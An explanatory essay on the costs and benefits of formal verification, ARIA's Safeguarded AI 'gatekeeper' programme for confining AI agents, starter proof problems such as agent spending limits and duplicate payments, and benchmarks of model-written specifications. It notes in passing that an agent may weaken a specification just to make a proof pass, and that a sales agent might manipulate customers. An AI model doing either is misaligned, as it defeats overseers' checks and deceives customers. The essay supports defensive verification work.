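A scenario can show how bad an event would be, but not how often to expect it. KPMG estimated that a cyber attack that disrupted Britain's railways for a week would cost about £1.8 billion, and rated the likelihood as "low". If that means once in ten years, the expected loss is £180 million a year. If it means once in a thousand years, the expected loss is £1.8 million a year. The rating is therefore too vague to determine whether a large verification project would be justified. Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* cites a much larger scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility, in which an attack on critical infrastructure adds about £30 billion to government borrowing.

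One way to avoid this problem is to ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a proof to be worth its price. Suppose verified screening software for DNA synthesis machines costs $10 million a year and has a 5 per cent chance of stopping an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The software would pay for itself if such an attack would otherwise happen once in 5,000 years. But many other precautions would pass the same test, because the assumed loss is so large.

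Choosing between precautions against the same catastrophe is easier. The catastrophe's frequency and cost affect every precaution equally, so the best one removes the largest share of the risk per dollar. This test favours a machine that provably won't make listed sequences over research towards a proof about the model that might request them. The test can't show whether to focus on preventing a pandemic or a national blackout, because their frequencies and costs differ and nobody knows either well.

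### When a proof pays for itself

For ordinary failures, a simple formula gives the yearly benefit $B$ of a proof:

$$B = f \times L \times s \times a$$

Here $f$ is the number of failures per year without the proof, $L$ the loss per failure, $s$ the share of that loss the proved property rules out, and $a$ the probability that the proof's assumptions hold. The count $f$ should exclude failures that tests and existing safeguards would catch.

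All the inputs in this example are assumed. A program fails once in ten years and each failure costs $10 million. The proved property rules out half of the failures, and its assumptions hold with probability 0.8. In millions of dollars:

$$B = 0.1 \times 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

Proving a program of 8,700 lines, the size of the original seL4 kernel, might take people 20 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, the proof would cost $4 million and pay for itself in ten years. Ammann quotes a higher figure for seL4, 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, which would take 13.5 years to pay back. If agents write the proof for $5 a line and human review costs $100,000, the total is $143,500, which would be paid back in a little over four months.

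The price per line matters less than it seems. Even if the agents' work were free, it would take three months to recover the cost of the review. A kernel may be harder to verify than cryptographic code, but at $50 a line the payback period would still be only about 16 months.

Upkeep matters more for proofs written by hand. If the initial cost is $C$ and upkeep costs $U$ a year, the payback time is:

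$$T = \frac{C}{B-U}$$

One small change to seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify. With one such change a year, the manual proof takes twice as long to recover its cost, and with two a year it never recovers it.

| Proof | Initial cost | Payback without upkeep | Assumed upkeep per year | Payback with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $4 million | 10 years | $200,000 | 20 years |
| By hand | $4 million | 10 years | $400,000 | Never |
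| By agents | $143,500 | 4.3 months | $50,000 | 4.9 months |

Comparing this program with a monitor for a power plant's learned controller shows what could change a ranking. Suppose the plant fails once in 20 years at a cost of $50 million, the monitor's property rules out 30 per cent of that loss, and its assumptions hold with probability 0.5. The probability is this low because a physical plant is harder to model than software. The expected benefit is then $375,000 a year. The monitor costs $500,000 to develop and $150,000 a year to maintain.

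| Change to the assumptions | Program: net benefit over five years | Plant: net benefit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.61m | $0.63m |
| The monitor costs nothing to develop | $1.61m | $1.13m |
| The monitor costs nothing to maintain | $1.61m | $1.38m |
| The plant's assumptions hold with probability 0.8 | $1.61m | $1.75m |
| A plant failure costs $100m | $1.61m | $2.50m |
| The program fails once in 20 years | $0.61m | $0.63m |

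With these inputs, the program still ranks first if either of the monitor's costs is removed. The plant ranks first if the model of it is better or the estimate of the damage is higher, and the two are almost equal if the program's failure rate is halved. Research that checks assumptions and records failures could therefore change the ranking more than cheaper proofs could.

The formula overstates the benefit of a proof when attackers can adapt. If a proof blocks one route and half of the blocked attackers succeed by another, the real benefit is half the calculated one. The rise in Verizon's figure for exploited vulnerabilities from 20 to 31 per cent within a year suggests that attackers do change routes. Failures caused by weather or worn equipment don't involve an adversary who can adapt, which is a point in favour of proofs about physical plant.

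### How one funder changed its priorities

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is useful evidence because the agency had to choose between these areas and then publicly changed its mind. David Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor as programme director, published the original plan in 2024. It proposed using frontier AI to help build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act only within agreed specifications. The plan had three strands, each meant to refute a common objection. The first would develop tools to specify safety in the real world, the second would train AI systems that provably meet such specifications, and the third would show that organisations would use them.

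The candidate applications included power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks, but not cybersecurity. Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understood and could measure, where lack of trust was holding AI back and better control could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These criteria cover benefit and tractability, but not the cost of a proof.

He also hoped for a much larger effect. Rival developers might find it in their interest to agree to use powerful AI only inside safe systems of this kind, if those systems arrived within about 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

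In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second strand, an £18 million award to one organisation for machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would arrive soon anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the award. The money went to the first strand, which covers tools for writing and checking proofs.

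ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus, although existing projects could finish. According to Ammann's programme page, rapid progress had disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. With such models in more hands, software defences became more urgent. In her revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. Dalrymple had also given the practical reason that researchers get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical systems.

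Several of these reasons fit the formula. More capable attackers raise the number of failures per year, and AI that writes proofs lowers the initial cost. Software is easier to model than a power grid, so a proof's assumptions are more likely to hold. But the decisions also depended on factors other than risk. ARIA stopped funding machine learning because it expected others to do the work. Fast feedback is valuable to a programme that ends in 2027, even if slower research would eventually prevent more harm.

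The choice would look worse if proofs turned out to address only a small share of cyber losses. Ammann's definition of pure cyber excludes misconfigured systems, deception and compromised suppliers, and attackers who can't find a flaw in the code can turn to any of these. In her call for proposals, she acknowledges that such routes need other defences. If attackers caused the same losses through those routes instead, the trillion-pound estimate would have little relevance.

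Cheap bug-finding could also weaken the case for proofs. Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and presents this as a reason for urgency, but defenders can use the same models. If repeated searches of the same program soon stopped finding serious flaws, and attackers found none either, then testing would have removed much of the risk that proofs are meant to remove. The case for proofs would be stronger if each new model kept finding more. Browser and operating-system developers could collect this evidence now by recording how many serious flaws each successive search finds.

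ARIA has set aside £20 million for verified security software and independent attacks on it, but Ammann's programme has yet to announce the teams. Their results could also count against choosing this area. A break-in through an error in a proof checker would be embarrassing but fixable, whereas repeated break-ins through incomplete specifications would mean that cheaper proofs had not solved the main problem. Even components that survive every attack will prevent little harm if nobody installs them, so Ammann treats adoption as the programme's ultimate test.

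The greatest risk of the choice is that companies could put learned controllers in charge of grids or medical devices before anyone has practical ways to verify them. In that case, the cancelled round of physical applications may turn out to have been the better investment. Ammann hopes the tools will carry over, but verifying a firewall doesn't produce a model of how a power line heats up or how a patient responds to a drug. Her open questions include the speed of expansion beyond cybersecurity and whether that expansion would justify another call for applications in 2027.

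## Problems that can be formalised now

The ratings in the comparison apply to whole areas, but a team formalises one problem at a time. Network checks rate highly, for example, but no tool can check the statement "the agent does nothing harmful online". A small team needs a way to tell whether a problem is suitable before spending months on it.

### Signs that a problem is ready

A problem is probably ready if it has these features:

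- **A narrow interface.** The component accepts a few kinds of input, produces a few kinds of output, and nothing can bypass it. A payment server that accepts one type of request qualifies, but a web browser does not.
- **A property that experts already agree on.** No accountant thinks that a customer should pay twice for one order.
- **Few states, or states with a regular structure.** A model checker can search millions of states, and a proof can cover infinitely many if the same argument applies to all of them.
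- **Assumptions that someone can monitor.** If a proof assumes that two clocks differ by less than a second, a program can measure the difference and raise an alarm.
- **A specification short enough to read.** If it takes an afternoon to read, several people can check it independently.

Ammann uses similar criteria in ARIA's call for verified security software. She also favours targets with a "tractability ladder", where an easy first version is useful by itself and prepares the team for harder ones. This is sensible for a small team, which may have to stop after the first version. The signs above show only that a proof is feasible. The leftpad function has most of them, but proving it correct prevents almost no harm. Ammann's criteria also require that the component protect many other systems and that someone be likely to install it.

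### Six problems to start with

The efforts in this table are rough estimates for two people who know the tools and can use AI agents to write proofs.

| Problem | First property | Tool | Likely effort | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate actions in agent protocols | The server never pays twice for one request number | Model checker | A week for the model, a month to connect it to the code | No double payment when testers drop, delay and repeat messages |
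| Spending limits | An agent's payments never exceed its limit in any 24 hours, across all sessions | Dafny or Lean | Two to four weeks | A thousand simultaneous requests cannot exceed the limit |
| Network separation of test environments | No path leads from the test environment to the internet | Reachability checker or SMT solver | Days with a complete list of machines, months without one | The tool reports every forbidden connection that a colleague secretly adds |
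| Parsers and cryptographic components | The parser accepts exactly the messages that the format allows | EverParse for parsers, Aeneas and Lean for cryptography | One to three months | Agreement with an independent program on millions of inputs |
| Low-dimensional control limits | A battery stays below its maximum temperature whatever the main controller requests | SMT solver or KeYmaera X | Two to four months, mostly for measurements | For several months, the battery behaves within the range the model predicts |
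| Small decision networks | The advice is acceptable for every input in a given range | α,β-CROWN | Two to six weeks | The tool settles every case, and replaying each counterexample confirms it |

The proof for spending limits is as short as the one for daily refunds. Most of the work is finding every way the agent can spend money. For example, a subscription that renews automatically may never pass through the gate again.

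For network separation, a program can check whether the list of machines is complete by comparing it with the machines that actually send traffic.

Parsers turn incoming bytes into structured data, and an attacker can often send them anything. One of the two bugs in the lean-zip experiment was in an unverified archive parser. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of an internet standard into a specialised language for data formats. EverParse then generates C or Rust code that provably follows the description. 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats, and people only have to review the format descriptions, which are much easier to read than the parsers. A team could start with the message format of its own agent protocol. For cryptography, it makes sense to start with a routine that has a published standard,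 since agents can already verify such code for a few dollars per line.

Barrier functions can be used to prove a control limit on two or three variables, and readings from a temperature sensor can be used to check the model continuously. Small decision networks are the least certain of the six problems because a property may rule out behaviour that experts accept, as happened with the collision-avoidance networks. A team should therefore show experts the property with examples and get their approval before running the verifier.

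Detecting manipulation has none of the signs that a problem can be formalised now. The interface is an open conversation, and experts disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The relevant states include what the other person believes and wants, which no program can monitor. A team could still formalise a small part of the problem. Suppose a sales agent quotes prices by naming products, and ordinary software inserts each price from the catalogue. The team can prove that every inserted price is correct. The software could also block digits in the agent's own text to stop it from typing a false price. The agent could still spell out a false price in words, or flatter or frighten the customer into buying.

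### A payment that must not happen twice

An agent orders a payment. The server makes the payment and replies, but the network loses the reply. The agent cannot tell whether the server received the order, so it tries again, and the customer pays twice.

To check this design, a team first has to decide what a state contains. Five facts are enough: whether the agent is ready, waiting or done; whether it has retried; how many requests are in transit; how many replies are in transit; and the number of payments, $n$. The following steps can happen in any order that the state allows:

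1. The agent sends the order and waits.
2. The server takes a request, makes a payment and sends a reply.
3. The network loses a request or a reply.
4. The waiting agent sends the order again, at most once.
5. The waiting agent receives a reply and is done.

"Never paid twice" means that $n \le 1$ in every reachable state. This sequence breaks the rule:

| Step | Agent | Requests in transit | Replies in transit | Payments |
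|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ready | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent sends the order | Waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The server pays and replies | Waiting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The network loses the reply | Waiting | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent tries again | Waiting, has retried | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The server pays and replies | Waiting, has retried | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The model has only 20 reachable states, and $n = 2$ in five of them. A model checker that looks for the shortest failure would return a different sequence, one step shorter, in which the agent retries while its first request is still on the way and the server pays for both. The fault can therefore occur without a lost message, so a more reliable network would not remove it.

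The usual remedy is for the agent to give each order a request number $k$ and use the same number when it retries. The server keeps a set $S$ of the request numbers of orders it has already paid. If $k$ is not in $S$, the server pays, adds $k$ to $S$ and replies. If $k$ is in $S$, it replies without paying.

With this change, the model has 17 reachable states, and none has more than one payment. That result covers one retry. An invariant covers any number of retries and any number of agents, where $n_k$ is the number of payments for request $k$:

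$$n_k = 1 \text{ if } k \in S, \qquad n_k = 0 \text{ if } k \notin S$$

At the start, $S$ is empty and no payments have been made. The server pays for $k$ only when $k$ is not in $S$, so $n_k$ goes from 0 to 1 in the same step that adds $k$ to $S$. No other step changes $n_k$ or whether $k$ is in $S$.

The proof treats paying and recording the request number as a single step, which a real server may not do. If the server pays and crashes before it records the number, the retry causes a second payment. If it records the number and crashes before it pays, it never pays but tells the agent that it has. When the account balance and the set $S$ are in the same database, the server can update both in one transaction that either happens completely or not at all. When an outside bank makes the payment, the server has to pass the request number to the bank, and the bank has to record it as well. The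 server also must not delete numbers too early. If it deletes them after a day, a retry on the second day causes another payment.

The model describes a design, so the team still has to check that the code matches it. The model is small enough for the team to turn every path through it into a test of the real server.

A server that never pays anyone satisfies "never paid twice", so the specification must also require that the payment eventually happens if the agent keeps trying and the network keeps delivering some messages. A simpler first check is to ask the tool for a run that ends with one payment and the agent's request fulfilled, because a design with no such run is useless.

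Even then, the agent may issue a new number for the same purchase. A language model that reads "error: timed out" may write a new call, or the agent may restart and lose its record of the order. The server then receives requests 17 and 18 and pays both. The theorem still holds because the server has paid each numbered request once, but it doesn't rule out paying twice for the same purchase.

Ordinary software can reduce the problem by creating the number when the customer approves the order and attaching it to every call for that order, so that the model does not choose the number. The software cannot calculate the number from the seller and price alone, because a customer may want to buy the same coffee twice in one morning. If the agent asks for approval again after a timeout, the software cannot determine whether the customer wants a second coffee or is repeating the first order. If a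 second payment has the same seller and amount, a monitor could hold it for a few minutes and ask the customer. This would catch many mistakes, but whether two orders are the same purchase depends on what the customer meant.

### How to find a wrong specification

Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a person means and what a program does. One of his examples is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears more than once. Only the user knows which is right, so no tool can fully check a specification, but there are several good ways to find mistakes in one.

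The easiest way to check a specification is to try examples. In the payment problem, a team could write down that two separate coffee orders should lead to two payments. This would expose a specification that forbids customers from paying the same shop the same amount twice.

Examples are most useful where people are likely to misunderstand each other. The tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is correct. Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Users only had to answer yes or no, so the method is practical for people who cannot read formulas.

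Deliberately broken programs reveal specifications that are too weak. Lahiri distinguishes soundness, which means that the specification accepts correct results, from completeness, which means that it rejects wrong ones. A team can estimate completeness by altering correct outputs and counting how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

$$\text{completeness} \approx \frac{\text{altered outputs rejected}}{\text{altered outputs tried}}$$

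In one case, GPT-4 had written a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The corrected version says that an element is in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists. Across the whole evaluation, automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed. How well the method works depends on the alterations, which should resemble real mistakes made by people and AI systems.

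In the payment model, a team can remove the line that makes the server store request numbers. If the checker still reports success, it is not testing the property. The team can also replace the server with one that never pays. "Never paid twice" still holds, which shows that the second property, requiring the server to pay, was missing.

Counterexamples can also reveal that a specification is too strict. If the model checker returns a sequence of events that every expert considers harmless, the team should change the specification before changing the program. It should record each such change, because an agent or a tired engineer may also weaken a specification just to make a proof succeed.

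Independent review is the slowest of these methods, but it can find omissions that all the tests miss. For example, a reviewer who has not seen the original request can explain in plain English what the formula permits, and the person who made the request can compare that explanation with what they wanted. For the payment server, the explanation would begin "for each request number", which might prompt someone to ask where the numbers come from.

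### How well models write specifications

Metz, a New York Times reporter, describes start-ups and large AI companies that are building systems to verify the world's software. He notes that someone must first specify how each program should behave. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified code, and only two of them require the model to write that specification.

*VeriContest* (2026) is a newer benchmark of about a thousand programming problems in Rust that scores specifications separately from proofs. A specification has to accept correct results and reject altered ones. In the first evaluation, proofs appeared harder than specifications. GPT-5.5, which had the highest scores, wrote correct specifications for 48.31 per cent of the problems and correct proofs for 13.95 per cent, each on the first attempt.

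That changed within months. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the problems. The run took about 35 hours and cost \$1,792, with a median of \$1.20 per proof. In a second run, the cheap model GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus took over the rest. That run cost \$643.

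Much of the improvement seems to come from the model, although the conditions were easier than in the first evaluation. Each agent had up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem, and could run Lean any number of times between checks. Serbanuta and colleagues also developed the tool they were testing. But 71 per cent of the proofs passed at the first official check, and Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when they tested it under the benchmark's original protocol.

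These agents did not have to work out what the programs should do, because experts had already written the specifications and the team only translated them into another notation. The 48.31 per cent figure for specifications has no comparable update, so current models may do much better, but nobody has shown by how much.

Other scores for writing specifications are lower and harder to interpret. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 164 short programming tasks. A specification passed only if a model could prove that it accepted every correct example, averaging about 756 per task, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best score was 28.05 per cent, or 46 tasks. But when Yang and colleagues applied the first half of the test to expert-written specifications, the best model could confirm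 only 50 of them. The low score therefore reflects the models' ability to write proofs in late 2025 more than the quality of their specifications.

The experts took "several person-weeks" to write and cross-check the 164 specifications. If that means four person-weeks, each specification took about an hour, and the functions were much simpler than a payment server.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts act at the same time, which would suit the payment example. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote valid TLA+ from plain descriptions for 87 per cent of 100 systems, but only 16 per cent of its specifications passed the model checker. This rose to 26 per cent when it was told which names the checker required. In the main test, 64 per cent of the leading models' failures were well-formed specifications with the wrong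 names, which is a problem of format more than of understanding. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models and found a pass rate of 8.6 per cent with the best prompting method. The other three methods produced no passes, partly because of missing files.

In *TLA+-Bench*, the specifications that passed are more worrying than those that failed. Of the 30 passing specifications produced by three leading models, nine described systems that never leave their initial state and another nine checked only that the variables had the right type, so 18 ruled out no interesting mistakes.

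Bisharat and colleagues also report a stricter test, which only five specifications passed. They replaced the checked property with "true" and counted a specification as meaningful only if the checker then reported a failure. This result is hard to interpret, because a system that satisfies the original property should also satisfy "true". A better test is to keep the property and break the system, as in the payment example.

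All of these specification scores come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Newer models may still write specifications that pass without checking much, because an empty specification is always the easiest to satisfy. A model can reasonably write the first draft, but the team should choose the examples and the broken programs itself.

### ARIA's call as a pattern for a pilot

Ammann's call sets out an eight-week cycle that a company could copy on a smaller scale. A "blue team" spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification. A "red team", which must come from different organisations, can watch all of this work and then attacks the component for one week. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and chooses its next target.

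Before the work starts, the blue team also has to state its threat model, meaning what an attacker can do. One of Ammann's examples is a control plane for WireGuard, software that creates encrypted connections between computers. The control plane decides which devices may connect to which others. An attacker in this example can interfere with control messages, try to register an unauthorised device, or take over a legitimate one. The team must prove that only authorised devices can learn about and reach the machines the policy allows them to, even when keys change or a device loses its access. The proof assumes that WireGuard's encryption works and that the identities given to the control plane are correct. This is a harder version of network separation because the permitted connections change while the system runs.

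One week is short for an attack, especially since the red team may have to test three to five components at the same time. The hackers in the HACMS programme had six weeks. Access to the work from the beginning should make up for some of the lost time, because the red team can look for gaps in the specification before the component is finished.

ARIA expects to pay each blue team £2.5 million to £3.5 million for 10 to 15 months, with two to four people in a typical team and an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. A pilot on one of the six starter problems should need far less. For the payment server, two engineers could spend two weeks writing and reviewing the specification, then four weeks writing the proof and connecting it to the code. In the seventh week, an outside tester would delay and repeat messages, crash the server when a crash is likely to cause errors, and try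 to make the agent issue new request numbers. The team should record the hours spent on each stage and whether each fault is in the proved part, the specification or the surrounding code. Few projects publish this information, and it would be more useful than the proof itself for deciding on a second pilot.

Results from ARIA's teams are not available yet. The first projects were originally due to start on 1 September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a later round, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. In early December, ARIA was still due to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", according to Ammann's programme page. The call requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to try the same attacks.
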